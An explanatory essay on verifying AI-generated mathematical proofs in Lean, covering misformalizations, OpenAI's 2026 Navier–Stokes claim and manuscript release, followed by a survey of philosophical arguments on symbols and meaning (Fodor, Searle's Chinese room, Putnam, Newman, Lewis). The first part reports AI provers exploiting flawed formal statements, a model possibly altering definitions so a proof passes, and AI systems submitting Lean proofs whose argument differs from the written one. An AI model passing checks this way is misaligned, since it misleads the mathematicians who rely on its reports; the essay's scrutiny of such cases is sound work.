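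The kernel is software and can have bugs, and its developers have already fixed at least one exploit. A model might also alter the surrounding definitions so that the kernel accepts a proof of something other than the intended statement. The maintainers therefore also run separate checking tools and inspect the solutions. In practice, a correct derivation of the wrong statement seems to be more common than either problem.

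*Formal Conjectures* calls a formal statement that does not capture the intended one a misformalization. A small detail of notation can cause one. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so `1 / 2 * 2` equals 0 for natural numbers and 1 for fractions. One contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x + 1, and wrote that the coefficient of every power of x must be odd. But in Lean, 3x + 1 also has a coefficient of 0 for x², x³ and every higher power, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Any statement that "every polynomial with odd coefficients has property P" would then have been true because no such polynomials existed, and Lean's kernel would have accepted a proof of it.

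Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 misformalizations. In 48% of them the formalizer misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a hypothesis, and in 35% overlooked how Lean handles numbers or other objects. Another 16 cases came from mistakes in the mathematical literature. The published version of Erdős Problem 728, for example, lacked an upper bound, which made the question trivial, so even a perfectly literal translation into Lean was no use.

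### Checked proofs of the wrong statement

Automated provers often find these mistakes by solving problems that should have been hard. For example, Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved the Lean version of Erdős Problem 480, but according to the mathematician John Baez, the proof was trivial and exploited an error in the formalization. The checker correctly certified the formal statement as a theorem, but that statement was not the problem Erdős had asked about.

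Erdős Problem 918 is similar. It asks for an infinite graph in which certain parts need at most ℵ₀ colors, where ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite number. A draft in Lean required exactly ℵ₀. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft, which helped reveal the ambiguity in the sources.

It can also be unclear which statement the author meant. In November 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) started a discussion on a forum for Lean users about a proof by Aristotle of Erdős Problem 124. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that somebody first had to check the formal statement. It turned out to include an unintended extra hypothesis, though Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, pointed out that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one,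 and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one from the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version all along and miswritten it later, which Lean cannot determine.

An audit of 100 statements sampled from the non-open part of the DeepMind collection found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended, so a prover could get credit for proving less than the source claims. People had already reviewed these statements, so the error rate may be higher for model-written statements that no one has checked.

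*AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalized part of the theory of machine learning, describes a checked proof of a misformalized goal as the most dangerous failure its team encountered. The three examples it gives are less alarming than this suggests. In each, the formal statement was false, and the AI agent kept leaving `sorry` in place of a proof and proposing larger and larger rewrites. Several rounds of AI review missed the mistake, and a person found it by constructing a counterexample. A false formal statement cannot get a complete proof as long as the kernel is sound and Lean's axioms are consistent, so the danger comes from a statement that is true in Lean but does not mean what was intended.

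Having others write the statement in advance protects against a claimant adjusting it to fit the proof. In 2026 mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, and a solution to the Hopf problem in geometry. The DeepMind collection already contained both statements, and formal proofs of those versions confirmed the results.

### A checked proof that differs from the written one

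On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a case in which the equations for fluid flow break down in finite time. The company published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. The formal theorem came from the DeepMind collection almost unchanged, so there is fairly good reason to think it states the right problem, but that reason does not apply to the paper.

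Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that their arguments differ. In one lemma, the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m by using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean theorem needs order m + 5, so it proves less. In another place, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. The weaker lemma was evidently enough for the Lean proof, since the kernel accepted the whole proof, but that check does not cover the stronger lemma in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper is correct.

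They explain that this can happen because the AI system receives a formal theorem and a written proof, then revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and no step compares the Lean argument with the written one. If the written proof is wrong, Lean can accept only a different argument. They tried this with a small example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a "proof" based on the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. It returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors.

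*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes an earlier, accidental case of the same thing. ChatGPT drafted a proof, and Aristotle formalized it in Lean. The researchers later noticed that a step in the draft was wrong, although the formal proof was complete. They had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics to find out why. Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked, and the researchers adopted it.

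Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it. The result applies to a procedure that must work for every possible text, so a careful mathematician may still be able to resolve the ambiguities in a particular paper.

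The discrepancy in the Navier–Stokes work is probably not fatal. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But the discrepancy is a practical problem for mathematicians, who read the paper to learn from the result. The mathematicians NPR interviewed for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had so far learned very little from it.

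### OpenAI's release of October 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results. Its announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, stated that the model had formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI did not keep to this practice in its much larger October release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that on 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, chosen from its model's work on roughly 4,000 problems.

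About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest have only written arguments. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some of the unformalized results could be flawed.

Errors appeared within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements, hypotheses and a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean would reject a derivation that depended on the wrong sign. But as the polynomial example shows, a model might still have produced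 a correct Lean proof while the mistake stayed in the paper. Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

Later assessments have been mixed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that lack Lean proofs. Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts in or near his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. He said the community would need time to accept the results. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI garbage, while Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era in mathematics.

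For the 42%, mathematicians can rely on the kernel to check the derivations, but they still have to compare the formal statements with the manuscripts' claims. That is much less work than refereeing every proof, though it takes someone who knows both the subject and Lean. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying modern physics, exists in the mathematical sense. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders cannot yet check the derivation or compare the theorem with the announcement.

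## Arguments that formal rules leave meaning out

When the kernel of the proof assistant Lean checks a proof about fluid flow, no step of the check depends on what a fluid is. Logicians designed formal systems to work this way, but it is unclear what role meaning then has. Some philosophers conclude that the meaning of a machine's symbols explains nothing the machine does. Others hold that the symbols mean nothing except to the people who use them. A further argument is that which formal rules an object follows also depends entirely on how someone describes it.

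### Whether content does any work

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the theory that thinking is a kind of computation. On this theory, a person who believes that it is raining has a sentence-like symbol structure in the brain that means it is raining, and reasoning turns such structures into others by formal rules. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), Fodor argued that mental processes therefore have access only to the formal properties of the representations they work on, which he called the formality condition. They cannot respond to whether a representation is true, or to the things it is about.

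One of his examples was SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970. A user typed orders in English to move colored blocks, and the program moved them and answered questions about where they were. But the blocks existed only as data in a simulation. If the program had beliefs about real blocks, they were all false, but this didn't affect its operations. It would have gone through the same steps if a real arm and real blocks had supplied the same inputs.

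The formality condition seems to lead to an unwelcome conclusion:

1. Reasoning consists of formal operations on symbols in the head.
2. A formal operation responds to the shape and arrangement of symbols and to nothing else.
3. So a symbol with the same form but a different meaning would have had the same effects.
4. A property that could have been different without changing the effects does not explain them.
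5. So what people's beliefs are about does not explain anything they do.

People often explain one another's behavior by the content of their thoughts. They say that a woman took an umbrella because she believed it was raining. If the argument is right, the content of her belief plays no part in explaining why she took the umbrella.

Fodor rejected the conclusion, but Stephen Stich came close to accepting it in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). He proposed that psychologists describe inner states by their form and their causes and effects, and leave out content, which he also thought too vague for science. His best-known case is Mrs. T, whose memory failed in old age. When asked what had happened to President McKinley, she answered that he was assassinated, but she could no longer say what an assassination was or whether McKinley was dead. It is hard to say whether she still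 believed that McKinley was assassinated. Stich argued that a psychologist need not decide, because a theory of form can describe how the inner sentence could still combine with others of the right form to produce new ones.

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) illustrates the problem with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered even if they had meant something else or nothing at all, because the pitch and loudness of the sound broke it. Similarly, a belief might have a meaning and cause an arm to move without causing the movement by virtue of its meaning.

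Fodor's answer, developed in *Psychosemantics* (1987), is that form and content correspond. A symbol's form determines what the machine does with it, as a key's shape determines which locks it opens. If the rules are sound, the symbol's effects also fit its meaning. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining the streets are wet. A rule that responds only to the forms "P" and "if P then Q" produces "Q", and the person comes to believe that the streets are wet. It is true that people with the first two beliefs tend to form the third, and this generalization is about content. For Fodor, psychologists can state their laws in terms of content, while formal operations are the mechanism that makes those laws hold.

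This explains why content is a good guide to behavior, but it doesn't show that content causes it. Dretske illustrated the point with vending machines. A coin's value corresponds to its size and weight because the mint makes them match. The machine responds only to size and weight, so a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight would buy the same candy bar.

Dretske himself replies by asking why the machine has the mechanism it has. The value of coins has no effect inside the slot, but it explains why an engineer built a slot that responds to discs of that size and weight. Dretske calls the coin a triggering cause, because it sets off the delivery, and he calls whatever explains the connection between coin and delivery a structuring cause. Similarly, addition has no effect on how dashes are manipulated in the pq-system, but it is the reason Hofstadter chose the rule he did.

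Both explanations depend on a designer's mind, so neither shows how content could matter in a mind that nobody designed. Dretske appeals to learning. A blue jay that eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, vomits and afterwards avoids any butterfly that looks like a monarch. Before the meal, some state of the jay's brain responded to the monarch's markings, and learning connected that state to avoidance because the state was correlated with monarchs. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why it now makes the bird turn away.

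Dretske explains a jay's avoidance of monarch butterflies by what the bird learned in the past. An exact copy of the jay, assembled by accident a minute ago, would avoid monarchs just as well without having learned anything, and Dretske accepted that the copy's states would not yet represent anything. In his account, content helps explain why an animal is built to behave as it does, while chemistry and form explain each particular movement. This gives content a smaller role than people usually have in mind when they say a belief made someone act, but a larger one than the meaning of a soprano's words has in shattering a glass.

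Michael Rescorla disputes the premise that computation is always formal. In *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013), he points out that many programs contain instructions about numbers. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers tells the machine to divide the larger by the smaller, keep the remainder, and repeat. Whether a machine does this depends on which numbers its numerals stand for. An example along the lines of Rescorla's has two physically identical machines that follow the digit rules for ordinary decimal arithmetic. One belongs to people who count in tens, and the other to people who count in thirteens:

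```
numerals entered:   20  and  15        numeral displayed:  5

read in tens:       20  and  15        greatest common divisor 5    correct
read in thirteens:  26  and  18        greatest common divisor 2    wrong
```

Rescorla describes two machines that display the same digit, though only the first has found a greatest common divisor. He concludes that content is part of what makes the first machine's activity a computation of the greatest common divisor. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2014), he adds that content can be a cause in the sense many scientists use, where a cause is something one could change in order to change the effect. For example, entering different numbers changes the number that comes out.

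Stich could correctly reply that the digit rules explain every digit on both displays, but those rules do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The three-cell register described earlier always follows its column rule, yet it often gives the wrong sum. A psychologist who wants to know how people add or judge distances correctly has to mention numbers or distances to describe what needs explaining. The argument that content adds nothing to an explanation is strongest for explanations of individual movements and weakest for explanations of success and error.

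### The Chinese room

Fodor and Stich disagreed about the role of content, but neither doubted that people's symbols could have it. John Searle argued that a symbol doesn't have content merely because a program handles it. He started with programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People say no when asked whether he ate the hamburger, although the story does not mention it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they had a "script" of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story.

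Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. He then receives two more batches, along with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and handing some of them back. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the characters he hands back answers. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English equally well, but there he knows that the stories are about hamburgers. He understands none of the Chinese, although he follows all the rules. Searle concludes that a computer running the same rules as a program would not understand it either.

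Ten years later he put the argument into steps. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, calls the first three of them axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. So programs are neither the same thing as minds nor enough to produce them.

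Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that minds have contents. The dispute is mostly about the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics, which Searle regards as a logical truth. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) reply that he cannot simply assume this axiom, because classical AI is a research program for finding out whether the right organization of symbols can produce thought. They estimate that the axiom provides 90 percent of the support for his conclusion. If they are right, the Chinese room thought experiment has to establish the axiom.

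The **systems reply** holds that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the batches of characters. The whole system may understand Chinese, though the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

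Memorizing the system might instead put two minds in one head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes how David Cole developed this idea. Schank's programs answered only a few questions about restaurants, but a program that could pass for a person would also have to answer when someone asked, in Chinese, how tall it was or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's or reflect his memories or opinions. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than the man, so his report that he understands nothing is not evidence about whether that other mind does. Jack Copeland made the related point that a part may do something the whole cannot. Modules in a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if the person cannot solve an equation.

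Searle thinks the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers prove understanding. He adds that someone could describe his stomach as processing information too, and nobody thinks stomachs understand. His demand for evidence is fair, but Cole and Copeland only need to show that the man's ignorance does not settle whether the system understands, and they seem to be right about that.

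In the **robot reply**, the computer controls a robot with a camera and arms, so its symbols for hamburgers have some connection with hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out move the arms, but he does not know this and still only matches shapes. He also notes that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that thinking is purely formal symbol manipulation, because the reply adds causes and effects in the outside world.

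Fodor defended a version of the robot reply in his 1980 comment on Searle's paper. He agreed that running the right program is not enough to have beliefs. But he thought that adding the right causal connections with the world might be enough, and that a connection running through a man in the robot's head was probably not the right kind. Searle had shown only that one odd connection fails. Searle also looks for meaning in what the operator knows, whereas on Fodor's view the connection matters whether or not anybody inside knows about it.

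Commentators on language models have revived the robot reply to Searle's Chinese room argument. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that models which handle images as well as text would recognize an apple if they saw one, so Searle can no longer say that they have syntax without semantics. Searle could answer, as he did before, that a camera only supplies more numbers. Whether that answer works depends on what gives a symbol its content, which the thought experiment cannot establish.

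The robot reply is compatible with Searle's axioms. A person can accept that syntax alone is not enough and still expect a programmed robot to have thoughts, because the robot has more than syntax. Searle says he has not tried to prove that computers cannot think. He argues against the thesis that any system running the right program must think, whatever it is made of.

**The brain-simulator reply.** Some of Searle's critics describe a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. If the brain understands the story, they argue, it is hard to see why the program wouldn't. Searle responds by having the man in the room follow rules for opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes instead of handling characters. Each pipe connection corresponds to a connection in the brain, and the system produces answers in Chinese, yet neither the man nor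 the pipes seem to understand. Searle concludes that the program copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to cause thoughts, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm produces no rain.

Searle applies his Chinese room argument to neural networks as well. In the 1990 article, he describes a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of one unit in a network. Nobody in the gym learns any Chinese. He sees no difference in principle between the gym and the room, because one person working step by step can carry out any computation that many people can do at once.

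The water pipes are a weaker case than the original room, where Searle could report from the inside that he did not understand. With the pipes, we have only the feeling that plumbing cannot think, and a person who looked at neurons without knowing what they do might feel the same about them. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons with chips one at a time, each chip doing what the old neuron did. He suggested that, on Searle's view, the patient would keep talking normally but at some point stop meaning anything by it. Searle could answer that the chips might share the brain's causal powers, since he allows that other materials might. But he would have to say what those powers are, beyond keeping up the pattern of signals, and in his two papers he leaves that to future biology.

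**The luminous room.** Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they think the same reasoning would also reject a true theory. They imagine a critic in the 1860s, when James Clerk Maxwell had just proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not enough for luminance. As proof, he waves a magnet in a dark room, and the room stays dark. Maxwell's theory was nonetheless correct. The room looks dark because the hand moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to make visible waves, so the critic is wrong to reject the theory because of how the room looks.

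Searle replies that waves have physical effects, whereas zeros and ones as such have none, except to bring about the next step of the program. A symbol's physical effects all come from the hardware, which doesn't matter according to the thesis he is attacking. He adds that the symbols could mean anything. In the room, he could interpret the characters as chess moves, and someone looking through the window could interpret them as stock-market predictions.

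David Chalmers has parodied the first part of this reply by arguing that following a recipe is not enough to make a cake, because recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly. The mistake is to confuse the written recipe with the baking. Likewise, a written program causes nothing by itself, but a machine that runs it has a definite causal organization, which many different materials could share. Defenders of AI can say that this organization is what matters for thought. Searle's remark about zeros and ones does not refute that claim, though it may still be wrong.

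### What Searle's scenario grants

Searle counts Newell and Simon among his opponents. He quotes their 1963 statement that the cognition they claim for computers is exactly the same as in human beings, and he cites a 1979 lecture in which Newell said that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system. His argument applies to those statements. The 1976 hypothesis, however, concerns intelligent action, and Searle grants from the start that a program could produce it. In his thought experiment, the room's answers match a native speaker's, and in discussing the robot he allows that a machine's behavior could be indistinguishable from a person's. Neither case would count against the claim that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence as Newell and Simon defined it.

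They would also say that some of the room's symbols designate things. The words "basket number two" in the 1990 rule book give the man access to a basket, though nothing in the room gives him the same access to a hamburger.

Simon answered Searle in a paper with Stuart Eisenstadt, published in 2002, the year after Simon died. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accepted that Searle had refuted the thesis that any program able to pass for a person in conversation must understand. They defended the weaker thesis that people can build programs that meet ordinary criteria for understanding, including a grasp of what words apply to. In *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* (1996), Horst criticizes the idea that symbols explain how thoughts come to be about things, but he denies that empirical research in cognitive science depends on that idea.

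Searle also grants that the room's answers to questions about the stories are correct, as any Chinese reader could confirm. The rules that produce these answers depend only on the characters' shapes, so the scenario is possible only if formal rules can track the meanings Chinese speakers give the characters. Searle denies only that the characters have those meanings for the room.

### A wall that runs a word processor

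Searle's remark about chess and the stock market suggests a more radical argument, that people may assign the program to the machine as freely as they assign meanings to its symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. He repeated the example in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

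Hilary Putnam had given a detailed version in 1988, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers sets out the construction in order to criticize it. A finite-state automaton is a very simple model of a computer, with a fixed list of states and a rule that determines which state follows which. Putnam's example switches between two states, A and B, and takes no input.

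Now take a rock and watch it from 12:00 to 12:07. Signals from its surroundings reach it all the time, so it is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice. Let s1 be the collection of all the conditions it passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on:

```
minute beginning   12:00  12:01  12:02  12:03  12:04  12:05  12:06
rock                s1     s2     s3     s4     s5     s6     s7
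automaton           A      B      A      B      A      B      A
```

Define A as "the rock is in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "the rock is in s2, s4 or s6". The rock then goes through A and B in exactly the order that the automaton requires. Different groupings would match it to an automaton with three states, or thirty. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical system runs every automaton of this kind. The argument has three steps:

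1. An object runs a program if someone can match its states with the program's states so that they occur in the right order.
2. Someone can do this for any sufficiently complex object and any program.
3. So every such object runs every program, and it is no discovery about a brain or a computer that it runs one in particular.

Chalmers rejects the first step because a program specifies more than what happens on one occasion. If it has the rule that B follows A, a machine running it would go to B whenever it was in A, however it got there. Putnam's matching covers only seven minutes under the conditions that happened to hold. If someone had opened a window at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that is not in the table. Programs also usually have states that never come up on a particular run. If the automaton also has the rule that D follows C, the rock would have to go to D if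 it were in C, but Putnam's construction does not mention C.

Chalmers then finds that inputless automata are so simple that many objects meet even this stricter standard. An object needs a clock, which goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. For example, an automaton might switch between A and B if it starts in A, and between C and D if it starts in C. We can label the clock's states A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D when it is at 2. The dial was at 1 on the actual run, but if someone had set it to 2, the object would have gone through C and D, as the automaton requires. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and many physical processes can serve as a clock.

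Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong models of minds and of most computers. After watching a rock for a minute, someone could label its states so that they match the steps a machine takes to add 5 and 2. But to count as running a program that adds any two numbers from 0 to 7, the rock would also have to give 7 if someone entered 3 and 4, and the right sum for every other pair. Rocks do not do this under any labeling fixed in advance.

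Chalmers also requires the parts of the object to match the parts of the computer's state, because a device that merely stored a record of its inputs could otherwise still match many programs trivially. A computer's state consists of many separate elements, such as memory cells. He requires each element to correspond to its own part of the object, and each part's next state to depend on the others in the way the program specifies. For a program with thousands of cells, the object must meet an enormous number of conditions. When somebody presses a key, WordStar changes the text on the screen through intermediate changes in particular cells, and nothing in Searle's wall is likely to correspond to those cells.

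In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) objects to the use of events that never happen. He defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which any open physical system, over a limited period, goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on one particular run. He applies it to a robot that supposedly has conscious experiences. If the robot's inputs are known in advance, deleting the parts of the program that those inputs never activate changes nothing that happens in the robot, so it would be strange if the deletion took away its experiences. This may be a problem for theories on which computation produces consciousness, but it is less of a problem for saying what a machine computes. A calculator that could give only the answer to 5 + 2 would not be an adding machine, even if nobody ever asked it for another sum.

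Searle concedes that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the wall, but he thinks a deeper problem would remain. Hearts pump blood and leaves carry out photosynthesis whether or not anyone is watching, but no physical property makes a voltage a 1 or a 0. An engineer has to treat it as one or the other. If he is right, whether something is a computer depends on how people treat it, as it does with money. A review in The New York Review of Books applies this point to psychology, arguing that a program cannot explain the mind if it takes a mind to say which program the brain is running.

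This goes too far. People choose which voltages to call 1, but once they have chosen, the behavior of the circuit determines whether the description fits, and for most programs no choice would make it fit. Still, more than one description can survive. Consider a circuit with two inputs, whose output is high if both inputs are high and low otherwise:

```
inputs          output      high = 1, low = 0      high = 0, low = 1
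high, high      high        1, 1  gives  1         0, 0  gives  0
high, low       low         1, 0  gives  0         0, 1  gives  1
low,  high      low         0, 1  gives  0         1, 0  gives  1
low,  low       low         0, 0  gives  0         1, 1  gives  1
```

With the labels in the third column, the circuit computes "and", since its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the labels in the last column, it computes "or", since its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The circuit meets the requirement about other inputs under both descriptions, so Chalmers's reply does not settle which function it computes. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir considers the possibility that one object runs several automata at once. He treats this as a threat to the claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind, because if the claim were true, the object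 might have several different minds.

A physicist who measured every voltage in the circuit would therefore know that it does not compute addition, but would not know whether it computes "and" or "or". An engineer who knew that a high voltage stands for "the door is closed", and that the output starts the elevator, would know that the circuit computes "and", because the elevator starts only if both doors are closed. Which function the circuit computes depends on what its voltages stand for, and that depends partly on things outside the circuit, such as the doors.

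## What could fix the meaning of a symbol

An engineer can find out what the voltages in the elevator circuit stand for by following the wires to the doors. The pq-system has no such connections, and its axioms and rule fit more than one interpretation of the dashes.

### Readings that the rules cannot separate

So far, n dashes have stood for the number n. They could also stand for 2n, or for the remainder that n leaves on division by 7, which mathematicians call n modulo 7. Here is one theorem under all three readings:

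```
                 --    p    ------    q    --------
n                2     +      6       =       8
2n               4     +     12       =      16
n modulo 7       2     +      6       =       1
```

The last line is arithmetic on a cycle of seven, like the days of the week. If Monday is day 1 and Tuesday is day 2, then six days after Tuesday it is Monday again, so 2 + 6 = 1. In every theorem the numbers of dashes satisfy a + b = c, and this equation stays true if we double both sides or take their remainders. The system is therefore sound under all three readings. It is also sound modulo 1, where every string of dashes stands for 0 and every theorem means 0 + 0 = 0.

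We can rule out some of these readings if we require completeness, meaning that every true string of the form `xpyqz` is a theorem. The string `-p-q---------` is true modulo 7, because 9 leaves the remainder 2, but it is not a theorem, so the reading modulo 7 fails. Completeness does not rule out doubling, since 2a + 2b = 2c exactly when a + b = c.

Adding multiplication to the system does not rule out the doubled reading. Suppose the system has a symbol t for multiplication and a theorem that means 2 × 3 = 6. If each numeral stands for twice its usual number, the theorem becomes 4 × 6 = 12, which is false. But if t now means "half the product of", the theorem is true again, because half of 4 × 6 is 12. The same change works for every product, since half of 2a × 2b is 2ab, which is twice ab. Anyone free to reinterpret all the symbols at once can make up for a change in one by changing the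 others.

### Shuffling the objects

Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), used the same kind of compensation on language in general. His permutation argument works in a world with just three objects: a cat, a dog and a cherry. Let the language have a name for each, the predicate "is a cat" and the verb "chases", and suppose the dog chases the cat. Now move each name to the next object, and adjust the other words to match:

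```
                ordinary reading             shuffled reading
"Felix"         the cat                      the dog
"Rex"           the dog                      the cherry
"Bing"          the cherry                   the cat
"is a cat"      applies to the cat           applies to the dog
"chases"        relates the dog to the cat   relates the cherry to the dog
```

"Felix is a cat" is true under both readings. Under the shuffled one, "Felix" refers to the dog, and "is a cat" applies to the dog. "Rex chases Felix" is also true under both. "Bing is a cat" is false under both, even though "Bing" refers to the cat under the shuffled reading.

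Any rearrangement π of the objects in the world gives a new reading of the language. A name that referred to the object a now refers to π(a), and a verb that related a to b now relates π(a) to π(b). A simple sentence is true under the new reading exactly when it was true under the old one, and the same holds for sentences built from simple ones with "not", "and", "every" and "some". Three objects have six arrangements, including the original, so there are five other readings that make the same sentences true.

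It might seem that the rivals would disagree if the world had been different. Putnam constructed a reading of "A cat is on a mat" to show that this need not happen. What the words apply to varies with the circumstances:

```
circumstances                               "cat"      "mat"     sentence
cat on a mat, cherry on a tree              cherries   trees     true
cat on a mat, no cherry on a tree           cats       mats      true
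no cat on a mat                             cherries   quarks    false
```

No cherry sits on a quark, so the reinterpreted sentence is false in the last case. It is true in exactly the same circumstances as the ordinary sentence, even though its "cat" often applies to cherries.

According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam meant the argument to reduce metaphysical realism to absurdity. He used that term for the view that truth is a match between words and a mind-independent world, so that even a theory nobody could improve might be false. He did not conclude that people fail to refer to cats. The table with the cat, the dog and the cherry is enough to show the narrower point that settling which sentences are true does not settle what their words are about.

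### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman had made a closely related point half a century earlier. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people can know only the structure of things they do not perceive. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, first explains that two systems share a structure if their members can be paired off so that related members of one go with related members of the other. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of people who know each other.

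Suppose we can say only that some relation gives the unperceived world a certain structure W. Newman objects that this claim conveys only how many things there are. It is true of any collection with the right number of members, because we can always list pairs of members that form W.

Russell could answer that a list of pairs is not a real relation, unlike being acquainted or being taller. Newman replied with an example of four objects called a, α, β and γ, where a is linked to each of the others and they are not linked to one another. A list of three pairs produces this pattern, and so does the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets". That relation is trivial but more than a list, so Russell would have to say that only important relations count. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of relations when, on Russell's theory, people know only which things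 the relations connect.

Demopoulos and Friedman point out in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that whether matter consists of atoms ought to depend on evidence, but on Russell's theory logic alone would answer every such question except how many things there are. Newman's remedy was to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as being next to something in space and time. Formal systems face a similar problem. However detailed the pattern among a system's symbols, if the symbols are about whatever in the world fits that pattern, they could be about almost anything.

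### Properties that are easier to mean

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument and looks for the flaw in it. He starts with a plainly workable way to give new words meaning. A detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, and the name comes to refer to whoever did them. This method relies on the other words in the detective's sentence already having meanings. If someone tries to introduce every word of a language this way at once, the only remaining requirement is that the whole theory be true, and nearly any world with enough objects can meet it. Lewis concludes that something else must limit what words refer to.

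Causation is an obvious candidate, since cats cause people to say "cat" and cherries usually do not. Putnam responds that any such proposal is "just more theory". The sentence "words refer to what causes people to use them" contains the words "refer" and "causes", and a shuffled reading can make that sentence true too. Lewis answers that the proposal requires the reading itself to connect words with their causes, rather than to make that sentence true. Similarly, writing "this map is right" on a map does not guarantee that it is right, and a map can be right without those words.

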